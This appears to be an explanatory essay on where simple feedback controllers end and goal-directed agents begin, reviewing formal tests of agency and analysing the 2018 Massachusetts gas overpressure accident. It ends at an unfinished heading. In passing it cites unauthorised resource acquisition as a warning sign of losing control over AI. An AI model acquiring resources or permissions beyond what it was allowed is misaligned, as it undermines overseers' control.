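# Where feedback controllers end and goal-directed agents begin in deployed automation

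## What a feedback controller does and what would count as acting like an agent

Automatic control uses devices and programs to hold machinery at a desired condition without a person adjusting it. It regulates the pressure in gas mains, the voltage on power grids, the temperature of chemical reactors and the air in office buildings. The basic unit is the feedback controller, a device or program that measures a quantity, compares it with a target, called the setpoint, and acts to reduce the difference. Many plants also run programs that plan ahead. Some of the newest are language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses which software tool to use at each step.

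A thermostat and a battery that trades electricity both seem to pursue goals. The thermostat holds a room at 20 °C, and the battery's software buys power when prices are low and sells it when they are high. Hardly anyone worries about the thermostat, and it would be useful to know whether that is because it is small or because of the kind of system it is. An agent, in the sense that matters for safety, picks its actions for their effect on some outcome. If one way of reaching that outcome is blocked, it finds another. It may acquire money or permissions, since these help with almost any goal, and it has no reason to protect anything its objective leaves out. Goal-directedness is the degree to which choosing actions for their effect on an outcome explains a system's behaviour.

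The source of a machine's goal does not separate the battery from the thermostat, although the battery can do things to a power grid that no thermostat could. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, uses that source to distinguish agents from control systems: agents generate goals of their own, while a control system gets its goals from its designers or from a process of selection. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, likewise observe that a person sets the thermostat's range and the thermostat sets nothing. But the battery's owner also wrote in its aim of making money, so this test puts both machines on the same side.

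Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, look instead at what a program can change about itself while it runs: its parameters, its strategy, the way its parts connect, or its objective. On their account, a system can run without human help and still have no agency if its control law stays fixed. On similar grounds, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does not count a thermostat as an agent, since a thermostat senses the effect of its own switching but cannot revise anything in response. Both papers judge a system by how it is built, but a fixed rule that controls enough could still do a lot of damage. This section therefore also considers how systems behave, starting with the simplest feedback loop.

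### The loop in a heated room

In a simple heating system, a sensor reads the room's air temperature and passes the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint and calculates a command. An actuator, here a switch or a valve, carries out the command, the heater warms the room, and the sensor reads the temperature again. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, describes industrial control loops in the same terms. The loop is closed because the output comes back as an input. A heater on a plain timer has no such return path, so it gives the same heat in mild weather as in cold.

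The simplest controller just switches something on or off. If it switched a heater both ways at exactly 20 °C, the heater would turn on and off rapidly, so designers leave a gap called the deadband. The heater comes on at 19 °C, goes off at 20 °C, and in between stays in whatever state it was last switched to. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) explains that narrowing the deadband reduces swings in room temperature but wears the equipment through more frequent switching. The swing can exceed the deadband because a radiator still holds hot water after its valve closes. In the paper's simulation of a heated room, a deadband of 1 °C gave a swing of about 1.7 °C, with the average temperature below the setpoint.

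### Proportional, integral and derivative action

A controller that can turn the heat up and down by degrees does better. The usual recipe is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the output $u$ from the error $e$, the setpoint minus the measurement:

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The constants $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$ are gains, which engineers tune for each installation. In the control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) explain the corresponding terms as responses to the present error, past errors and the future error predicted from the current trend.

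The proportional term heats harder the colder the room is now. It has a flaw that one can find without any mathematics. A room in winter leaks heat all the time, so the heater has to keep running, but a purely proportional controller gives no extra heat once the error reaches zero. The room therefore settles a little short of the setpoint, at just the error that calls up the heat it needs. If $K$ is the number of degrees by which each unit of output eventually warms the room, then a disturbance that would have cooled an uncontrolled room by $\Delta$ degrees leaves a lasting error of

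$$e_{\text{final}} = \frac{\Delta}{1 + K k_p}.$$

$K k_p$ was 8 in the simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, and a 3 °C drop in outdoor temperature left the room a third of a degree too cold. A higher gain reduces this error but doesn't remove it, and too high a gain makes the loop oscillate.

The integral term removes the remaining error by adding up the error over time. If the loop settled with some error left over, the sum would keep growing and so would the output, which means the loop would not have settled. The only possible steady state therefore has zero error. Åström and Murray's proof of this assumes only that an equilibrium exists, not that the room's physics is linear.

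The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Combining it with the proportional term is equivalent to extending the error's recent trend in a straight line for a time $k_d/k_p$ and acting on the predicted error. This is the only prediction a PID controller makes, and most installed controllers make no prediction because they use only the proportional and integral terms. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers used only those two terms, 3.7% used all three, and 1.9% used something more advanced.

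The integral term can also cause a problem that engineers call windup. If the heating plant shuts down for the night and the controller stays on, the error persists and its sum grows for hours. In the morning, that sum holds the valve open long after the room has warmed. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated eight hours of this, and the room overshot by more than 6 °C. A correction that stops the sum from growing while the valve is at its limit kept the overshoot below half a degree. The room overheats because of the accumulated sum, and nothing in the controller chose that sum for its later effect. Yet somebody who saw only the morning might think the system was making up for lost time or storing heat for the next cold night. Behavior that looks purposeful can come from a mechanism this simple, which is a reason to look at the mechanism first.

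### The layers above the loop

A large factory has thousands of these loops, each of which needs a setpoint. A supervisory controller is a program that chooses setpoints for lower-level controllers, which operate the equipment. It can be as simple as a timetable. One facility in the review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues uses a setpoint of 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 60 °F (about 16 °C) the rest of the time. A supervisory controller can also be a model predictive controller, which computes the best sequence of actions over a future period, carries out the first action, and then computes a new sequence.

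In chemical plants, the control layers differ mostly in how fast they work. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) puts an economic optimiser at the top, which revises production setpoints every few hours or days. A supervisory layer, usually model predictive control, implements those setpoints. Below it, the regulatory layer acts within seconds to correct for fast disturbances. An electricity business may add market software above these layers to decide when to charge a battery and when to sell its power. That software also acts on the equipment through the layers below it.

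Where AI is used in an industrial plant depends on its type. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) issued in December 2025 with partners in five other countries, places predictive machine learning mostly in the operational layers, from field devices up to site-wide supervision. It places language models mostly in the business networks above, where they often work on data exported from the plant. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

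Separate protection systems handle those decisions. NIST describes the most familiar kind, the safety instrumented system. It uses sensors, logic, and valves or breakers only to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in them could not disable it. Some newer designs let the two systems exchange data or put both in one device.

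This layering makes it harder to rank systems by how much they can do. A planner at the top may be able to write only one setpoint, but that setpoint can affect every loop beneath it. The loop at the bottom will track a bad setpoint as closely as a good one.

### Features that might make the difference

A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it predicts the results of its actions when choosing among them. Someone who lights the stove at five so that the kitchen is warm at seven has a horizon of two hours. A thermostat has no planning horizon. This is true even if it follows a timetable that turns the heating on at five, because the person who wrote the timetable made the prediction.

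A learned model predicts how the controlled system will respond, and it is fitted to data rather than written down by engineers. A tenant who has learned over several winters that the back bedroom takes an hour to warm up has something like one. An engineer would instead write an equation in which the room gains heat from the heater, the sun and the people in it, loses heat through the walls, and changes temperature more slowly the more heat its contents can hold. The two approaches can overlap, since an engineer can write the equation and then fit its coefficients to the building's records. The distinction matters because a fitted model may contain regularities that nobody put there and nobody has checked.

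Action breadth is how many kinds of things a system can change, and whether the list of them is closed or open. A light switch has a closed list with one entry. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can call a calculator but cannot browse the web, and so can do very little of what it might set out to do. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts permissions and connected systems along with tools, which seems right. A program that can write and run code, or ask for wider access and get it, has an open list, so its designers cannot say in advance everything it can change.

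*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a similar set of features (how a system generates actions, how it models their outcomes, and whether it adapts) and treats each as a matter of degree. The features can also vary independently. A building controller might plan a day ahead but control only a valve, while a language-model agent with many tools might hardly plan past its next step. If the features always increased together, we could not tell which one mattered.

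### What agent-like behaviour would look like

Resource seeking means building up energy, money, capacity, computing power or permissions beyond present need because they help later. Filling the car the night before a long drive is a mild everyday case. Chin and colleagues report from earlier work that "unauthorised resource acquisition" is one warning sign for loss of control over AI. The word "unauthorised" matters because a controller that heats a water tank at night for the morning's showers also meets the definition of resource seeking, but its designers installed the tank, chose its size and gave the controller a valve to fill it with. The same is true of an example that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mention, in which a control system cools a building ahead of time so that a heat-storing material in the walls can absorb later heat.

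Storage like this uses a channel that the designers provided, and the size of the tank limits it. It would be different if a controller gained resources outside such a channel, for example by getting the building's grid connection enlarged, drawing on a neighbour's tank, or obtaining a password it had no current use for. Storing heat is evidence of planning, but obtaining the spare password would be evidence of something closer to what safety researchers worry about. Money is an intermediate case. A trading battery's profits have no obvious cap, so much depends on whether the software can spend them or they just go to the owner's account.

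A side effect is a consequence of a system's action that its objective or setpoint does not include. For example, someone who opens a window to cool the bedroom may also chill the hallway. The simplest feedback loops cause side effects constantly. No one would call the valves in a heating system agents, yet they affect each other when several circuits share one supply. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe how moving one valve changes the pressure, and therefore the flow, in the other circuits. The other valves then move to correct their flows, and the whole set may keep oscillating without settling.

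A side effect alone is little evidence that a system is acting like an agent, so its cause needs examining. A feedback loop causes harm outside its target because it measures one variable and does not respond to others. An agent might cause harm because the best way to reach its objective involves that harm. If someone blocked that method, one would expect the agent to cause similar harm in another way.

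### The questions for each case

Each case section below ends with a sentence or two on what the system senses, what it can change, how far ahead it looks, where its model of the plant comes from, and what happened that its objective did not account for. The room thermostat senses one temperature, operates one switch, does not look ahead and has no model. The main effect its objective omits is the wear that switching causes to the boiler. For these omitted effects, it also matters whether people observed them in a running plant, produced them in a simulation like the heated room above, or calculated what a system with that objective would do.

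## Tests that tell an agent from a device

Philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1940s about whether machines like the thermostat have purposes, and some of their answers can be used as tests for any controller. The thermostat is a good test case because nobody disputes how it works, so any difference between two tests' results comes from their definitions of an agent.

### Purpose as error correction

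Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed the most permissive test in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They classified objects only by behaviour, meaning the relation between input and output, and left internal structure to a separate kind of study. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. They admitted that this was vague and used feedback to make it more precise, calling behaviour "teleological" when the remaining distance from the goal controls it. A thermostat and its heater meet this definition.

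Not every machine has a goal. A roulette wheel is designed to have none, a clock runs in an orderly way without moving toward any final state, and a gun can serve its user's purpose without having a goal of its own. A torpedo that homes in on its target does have a goal. By the same reasoning, a heater on a plain timer has no goal, because it runs like a clock.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors also separated predictive from non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. A thermostat is non-predictive like the amoeba, but a PID controller with a derivative term is arguably predictive, since it acts on a predicted error. Under this classification, nearly every working loop in a chemical plant is purposeful. That may be a fair use of the word, but it doesn't help an engineer pick out the few controllers that need watching.

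### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The first uses its physics, as a cook does when judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The second uses its design, as most people do with an alarm clock, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third is the intentional stance, in which the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs if this strategy yields many reliable predictions about it. His examples include the thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

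Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepted most of this but not the thermostat example. His "unity condition" allows talk of wants and thoughts only when it unites episodes that have nothing simpler in common. His example is an animal that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement account for all of its feeding, so there is no need to mention a desire for food. If an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, getting food may be the only thing those episodes share.

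The thermostat fails this condition because one short rule, "close the switch below 19 °C", covers everything it does. A building controller might hold 20 °C by opening the blinds one day, running a heat pump early on another and cutting the ventilation on a third. It would come closer to passing if no short rule covered all three actions. Bennett treats this as a matter of degree. His condition depends more on action breadth than on planning horizon, since a system with a single valve has few ways to show that it can reach the same end by different means.

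### Weighing a rule against a goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their observer records a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ and compares two ways of predicting the outputs. A "device" description $d$ maps inputs and past outputs directly to the next output. An "agent" description names a goal $u$ and predicts what a nearly rational pursuer of that goal would do, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer averages over many descriptions of each kind:

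$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the behaviour expected of an agent with goal $u$. The weights can favour simplicity: a description that takes $\ell$ bits to write down gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. If the observer starts out undecided between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}.$$

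Orseau and colleagues tested whether an object moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons was better described as an agent or a device. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were roughly 900 to one in favour of an agent. A 66-step path to the blue balloon still counted as an agent's, although 36 steps would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. When the object turned whenever it met a wall, a simple turning rule predicted its movement better than a goal of avoiding walls did, although it looked a little as if it had that goal.

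"Agents and Devices" treats the thermostat as a borderline case because "start heating if the temperature is below the setpoint" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setpoint". If both descriptions predict the same switching, more data cannot separate them, and the odds depend only on their lengths. If the goal description were three bits shorter, the agent reading would be eight times as likely as the device reading. Three bits is less than a single typed letter, so a different description language could reverse the verdict.

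Real heating records may be less evenly balanced between "agent" and "device". A thermostat with a deadband lets the room cool to 19 °C before it acts, which is odd for an agent whose goal is 20 °C, unless the goal also includes sparing the boiler. Windup is stronger evidence, because no sensible goal about room temperature predicts the overheating that follows a night's shutdown. A record of such mornings would shift the calculation towards "device".

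Complexity can make a system more likely to count as an agent. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it, which means explaining its behavior in terms of goals. A large neural network that ran a cooling plant might count as an agent for the same reason, even if it could not adjust to a new pump.

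### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that the calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock may fit a pipe perfectly and stop the water, but only by accident. They proposed that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a new price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay as it was if the pipe were wider.

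The definition separates ordinary variables, such as the position of a switch, from mechanism variables, which determine how the ordinary ones respond to each other. The controller's decision rule is one mechanism, and the way the heater turns a command into heat is another. An experimenter changes the heater's mechanism and checks whether the decision rule changes with it. A thermostat that switches on when someone opens a window fails the test, because its output changes under the same rule. The system must also have a chance to learn about the change, for example over many trials.

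Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat connected to a heater that has been altered to cool the room. If the room is at 18 °C and the thermostat calls for heat, the unit cools the room and the thermostat keeps calling for heat. A PID controller would do worse than a simple switch, because its integral term would keep increasing the output and so cool the room even more. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent.

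The example extends to a planner. A room loses 1 °C an hour, and a program models its heating unit as adding 2 °C an hour. Each hour the program picks the setting it predicts will bring the room closer to 20 °C. At 19 °C it predicts 20 °C with the unit on and 18 °C with it off, so it switches the unit on. But the unit now removes 2 °C an hour, and the room falls to 16 °C. If its model is fixed, the program then predicts 17 °C for "on" and 15 °C for "off", and makes the same mistake again. A longer planning horizon wouldn't help, because every step of the forecast would contain the same error.

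A planner that refits its model does better. After one hour it compares the predicted 20 °C with the measured 16 °C and revises the unit's effect from +2 to −2. It now predicts 13 °C for "on" and 15 °C for "off", so it leaves the unit off. It still can't warm the room, but it has stopped making things worse, and in summer it would use the unit correctly. This recovery depends on what the engineers allowed the fit to change. If they had required the unit's effect to be positive, the estimate could fall no lower than zero, and the planner would predict the same temperature for both settings.

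On this test, a learned model counts towards agency only if it keeps learning, so a simple self-tuning heating controller is an agent and an elaborate neural network with frozen weights is not. Kenton and colleagues accept the second result. They say a policy trained by reinforcement learning is in general not an agent after training, but the training process is one, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Likewise, a thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler.

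Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether its designers and training run are treated as part of it, because the adaptation happens there. It also depends on how long the system is observed. If a supplier retrains a controller every week, the controller alone will not adapt during an hour-long accident, but the controller and supplier together will adapt over a year. Both are correct, but an operator trying to stop the accident needs the description of the controller alone.

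### A score for a chosen goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a utility function improves predictions of a system's decisions over random guessing. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$,

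$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

$D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For each attainable level of success at $U$, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure can therefore recognise that a system is pursuing a goal even if it does so imperfectly.

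To apply this to a thermostat, suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. Let $U$ be +1 when the switch is in the position that brings the room closer to the setpoint and −1 when it isn't. A thermostat that is always right scores $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. If a faulty sensor makes it wrong one time in five, it scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures for a mouse that always runs towards cheese and one that does so four times in five.

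If $U$ instead rewards low energy use, the score is 0, because a policy aimed only at saving energy would ignore the temperature and so predict this thermostat's switching no better than a coin toss. The thermostat's goal-directedness can therefore be measured only relative to a named goal, since the same device is as goal-directed as possible towards comfort and not at all towards saving energy.

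When a cooler replaces the heater, the thermostat picks the worse position every time. It still scores 0.69 for comfort, because the measure gives the same score for reliably defeating a goal as for reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would give −0.69. Neither version detects whether the thermostat's rule has adapted.

When the goal is unknown, researchers can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. In an experiment on a 4-by-10 grid, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35 because the policy kept heading for the nearest target squares, which a narrower goal described well. This suggests that records from mild weather,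 when almost any setting keeps the room comfortable, provide little evidence of a heating controller's goals.

One of their theorems is relevant to resource seeking. Suppose a controller heats a water tank at night, and its decisions affect the morning's showers only through the tank. Its score for the state of the tank must then be at least as high as its score for the showers. A high score for stored heat therefore doesn't show whether the controller stores heat for its own sake or for later use.

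### Searching and steering

Demski's *Selection vs Control* splits optimisation into two kinds. Selection means generating options, evaluating them and keeping the best, as a program does when it tries thousands of heating schedules on a computer model. Control means acting when there is only one run and each action affects what is possible next. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A thermostat is also pure control, since it stores a target but never compares alternatives.

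Powerful controllers usually contain a selection process. A chess program can play each game only once, but it examines many possible moves before making each real one. Model predictive control works the same way. The planner with the fixed model shows that selection can succeed while control fails. After the heater became a cooler, the planner's search kept finding the best option according to its model while the room got colder. Demski compares the difference between selection and control to that between a map and the territory.

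Demski was responding to a paper on mesa-optimisers, which are learned programs that carry out optimisation. That paper counted a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. The definition excludes thermostats, but it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated things without apparent search. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents at some point before search appears, but ends the post somewhat unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing one.

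### A checklist

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also argues that the thermostat fails a formal minimum for agency. An agent must have all five of standing intent, perception of its situation, appraisal of what matters, selection within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. The paper holds that a thermostat does not appraise, because appraisal must draw on something beyond the current input and weigh how much the situation matters, and comparing a reading with a stored number does neither. It classes the thermostat as a "delegated system", along with a chatbot without memory, while a coding agent that uses tools meets the minimum.

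An ordinary predictive controller is not among the paper's seven illustrative systems, and it would be hard to classify. It scores each candidate action by its predicted results, which looks like a graded appraisal based on expected consequences. On a generous reading it might pass, even with a fixed model. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) also leads to this result, since it treats deliberation with a model as the mark of genuine agency and counts thermostats as agents only in a loose, metaphorical sense. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude the predictive controller.

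### Objections and replies

A common objection is that every system optimises something, since one can invent a utility function that any given behaviour maximises. Even a falling stone could be said to have the goal of following its exact path. Orseau and colleagues reply that such a goal takes longer to state than the physics does. MacDermott and colleagues exclude utility functions over the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy would get a perfect score on some function of that kind. Kenton and colleagues' reply is harder to rebut, because no invented utility function will make the stone respond to a wider pipe.

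Another complaint is that the verdict depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues grant this and call their probability subjective. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar charge against the adaptation test, because one can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when those variables are included. Dennett answers that belief is an objective pattern, though only someone using the intentional stance can see it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests that people stop asking whether a system is an agent and ask how far it makes sense to treat it as one, given what they know. The problem seems manageable for plant equipment, since engineers can write down in advance which components count as the system, which outcomes they will measure and how long they will watch. Most remaining disagreement is then about those choices.

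A more serious objection is that internal structure matters more than behaviour, because behaviour shows only what a system does in the conditions it has met. MacDermott and colleagues largely concede this. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. They expect that reading a system's algorithm could identify its goals more reliably, but in 2024 they judged the methods for doing this with neural networks immature. This is a difficulty for large learned controllers and language models, but less of one for ordinary controllers, because an engineer can read a PID formula or a planner's objective directly.

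### Tests on a working controller

The easiest first step is to read the program and its settings, which show whether the program searches over future actions, what objective it uses and whether anything refits its model while the plant runs. For a PID loop with fixed gains, this answers most of the questions in the tests above.

Reversing an actuator on a live gas main would be reckless, so the full adaptation test should be run in a simulator connected to the real control software. On the plant itself, an engineer could make a smaller change, such as partly closing a hand valve so that each command has half its usual effect, and leave it there for longer than the controller's refitting interval. Bigger commands alone would not show adaptation, because an integral term also produces them when the plant responds weakly. A better check is to clear the accumulated error, feed in the same recorded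 readings as before the change, and see whether the program now responds differently. Maintenance records can also help, since a replaced boiler or a stuck valve is an unplanned adaptation test.

If a system has several actuators, an engineer can disable the one it normally uses and see whether the system reaches the target another way. This test is close to an experimental version of Bennett's condition. If the system passes, the engineer would still need to check the code, because a programmer may have written the fallback as a fixed rule.

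The comparison between devices and agents can use existing logs, given a model of the plant to work out what a goal-seeking system would have done. The most useful parts of the logs are those where following a rule and pursuing a goal would lead to different actions, such as the morning after a shutdown. MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so in practice it needs a simulator as well as logs. In the simulator, MEG could show whether the controller's decisions track something its objective doesn't include, such as the charge left in a battery at midnight.

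## Pressure regulators in the 2018 Massachusetts gas explosions

On the afternoon of 13 September 2018, stoves and boilers began setting houses on fire in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts. Two pressure regulators in Lawrence had opened fully and released high-pressure gas into low-pressure pipes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the main account in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). Its investigators tested both regulators afterwards and found that they worked as designed. The accident therefore shows that a very simple feedback controller can cause serious damage even when no part of it is broken.

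### How the regulators held the pressure

Gas reached the valley's regulator stations at about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) and left them at about 0.5 psi, roughly the pressure under a foot of water. Houses had no regulators of their own, so appliances ran at the same pressure as the main in the street. Fourteen stations fed the network, and too much gas from any one could affect every customer.

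A regulator is a valve that adjusts itself. In the simplest design, a spring pushes the valve open, and the gas pressure downstream pushes it closed by pressing on a flexible diaphragm. The valve opens further when customers use more gas and the downstream pressure drops, and closes a little when they use less and the pressure rises. The spring's tension fixes the setpoint. A small pipe called the sensing line carries the downstream pressure from the main back to the regulator, so it serves the same purpose as the temperature sensor in a heated room.

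Each station had two regulators, one after the other on the same pipe. At the Winthrop Avenue station in Lawrence, the setpoint was 11 inches for the "worker" regulator and 14 inches for its backup, the "monitor", according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Incident Report* (2022). In normal operation the monitor's reading stayed below 14 inches, so the monitor stayed open and the worker controlled the pressure. If the worker had jammed open, the pressure would have risen to 14 inches and the monitor would have held it there. This arrangement protects against a broken valve, but both regulators took their readings from the same cast-iron main.

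### The afternoon of 13 September

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, the local utility, was replacing old cast-iron mains along South Union Street with plastic ones. It had installed the new main in 2016 and connected it to the network, but left the regulators' sensing lines on the iron main. This caused no trouble while the two mains were connected, because they were at the same pressure.

Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew working half a mile north of the station closed the valves on a small bypass pipe between the two mains and then cut the pipe. This isolated the iron main, and its pressure began to fall. According to the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018), an interim report, the regulators started to open further after a drop of about a quarter of an inch of water. The extra gas went into the live network and none reached the iron main, so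 the pressure reading kept falling and the regulators kept opening until they were fully open.

The error grew towards 11 inches for the worker regulator and 14 for the monitor, and adding gas to the live pipes could not reduce it. The monitor was the backup, but it failed along with the worker because one event had cut off both readings, which engineers call a common mode failure.

NiSource, the parent company of Columbia Gas, recorded a sudden rise in pressure at its monitoring centre in Columbus, Ohio, at 3:57 p.m. The first alarm came at 4:04, at 15.02 inches of water column, and a second monitoring point reached 16.94 inches a minute later. The staff in Ohio could see the pressure but could not close any valves, so at 4:06 they telephoned a technician in Massachusetts. The first emergency call reached Lawrence at 4:11. At about 4:30, a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard a large flow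 of gas, turned down the setpoints of both regulators and isolated them. At 5:19, workers still measured 2.5 psi at a house near the construction site, about five times the normal pressure. Crews did not confirm that the whole network was shut down until 6:27 the next morning.

One house exploded and its chimney fell on a car, killing an 18-year-old man inside. Another 22 people went to hospital, including three firefighters, and seven more firefighters had minor injuries. The fires and explosions damaged 131 structures and destroyed at least five homes. Gas appliances started the fires that caused most of the damage. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to evacuate, and 10,894 customers lost gas service, some because it was shut off as a precaution. Columbia Gas took three months to restore service to most customers in the affected area.

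### Why it looked like the pursuit of a goal

As the reading fell, the regulators opened their valves further until they reached full capacity, and they continued to supply gas for half an hour while houses burned. Each regulator could move only one valve and responded only to the present reading, although someone who saw only the valve positions might have suspected a single-minded agent. A regulator did not predict the pressure a minute ahead, and it had no model of the pipes, so it could not detect that opening the valve no longer raised the reading.

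When the crew cut the bypass, they accidentally ran something close to the adaptation test. The regulators failed it because they kept following the same rule even though their actions now had a different effect. The technician at Winthrop Avenue did adapt. From the sound of the gas, which the regulators could not detect, he concluded that far too much was flowing. The regulators did nothing to counteract him as he turned down the setpoints and isolated the station, after which the noise began to fade.

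A more sophisticated controller might not have done better. A planner with a fixed model would have repeated its mistake, as it did when the room's heater became a cooler. A planner that refitted its model might have detected that the valve no longer affected the reading. But it would have had no basis for choosing a closed valve over an open one unless its engineers had programmed it to close the valve when a reading stopped responding. Engineers could also add such a rule to a simple regulator, or give it a second gauge on the live main.

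### Whether the regulators were seeking resources

The regulators fit part of the definition of resource seeking, because gas is a store of energy and they let in far more than the valley was using. They don't fit the part about the resource helping later, because no future use of the gas influenced the valves.

The regulators overfilled the network because they were correcting the pressure in an abandoned main that they could no longer fill. A system that was stockpiling gas might also have opened its valves fully, so the valve record from that afternoon isn't enough to rule out that explanation. But if somebody had pumped air into the abandoned main until its pressure rose above 14 inches, both regulators would have closed and stayed closed, even if the live pipes had run empty. A system trying to build up a reserve would have kept filling the live pipes, so "resource seeking" is not a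 fair description of what the regulators did.

### The missing work order and the missing protection

Columbia Gas prepared a work package, with drawings and instructions, for each planned construction job on South Union Street, and the crew followed its instructions correctly. But the company never prepared a package for moving the Winthrop Avenue sensing lines. The NTSB traced this omission to the company's planning and record-keeping. The field engineer relied largely on digital maps that did not show sensing lines. The department that maintained the regulators knew a good deal about where the lines ran, but it did not take part in the formal plan reviews, where its signature was optional. A construction leader had emailed that department in October 2016 about eventually moving the lines, but by 2018 nearly all the project's staff had changed, and nobody had turned the email into a work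 order.

In 2015 NiSource warned its staff that a broken or blocked sensing line would make a regulator open further and could lead to a catastrophe. The precautions in that notice covered only digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew on South Union Street was more than 2,000 feet away. In 2018 the NTSB reported that, until about four years earlier, Columbia Gas had required a technician to watch the pressure during this kind of work. NiSource denied that such a policy had ever existed, and investigators found no document confirming the policy.

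The NTSB named weak engineering management as the probable cause and inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing cause. Yet the two regulators met the federal rules, which required that no single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", should disable both. Isolating a main half a mile away was also a single incident. A similar accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, when a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main with the sensing lines still attached. The regulators opened and sent excess pressure to more than 750 customer lines, though nobody died.

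The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require protection that no single operator error or equipment failure can defeat. It also listed precautions the company could have taken during the work, including relief valves, temporary valves that slam shut, and staff posted at critical points to close valves by hand. A relief valve on the live main would have vented gas once the pressure got too high, regardless of where the regulators' sensing lines were attached. NiSource has since mapped the sensing lines for all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs and started installing automatic pressure-control equipment. The rebuilt network in the Merrimack Valley carries gas at high pressure and has a regulator at each customer's meter, so a fault in the main is much less likely to reach many homes at once.

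### The overfilled reservoir at Taum Sauk

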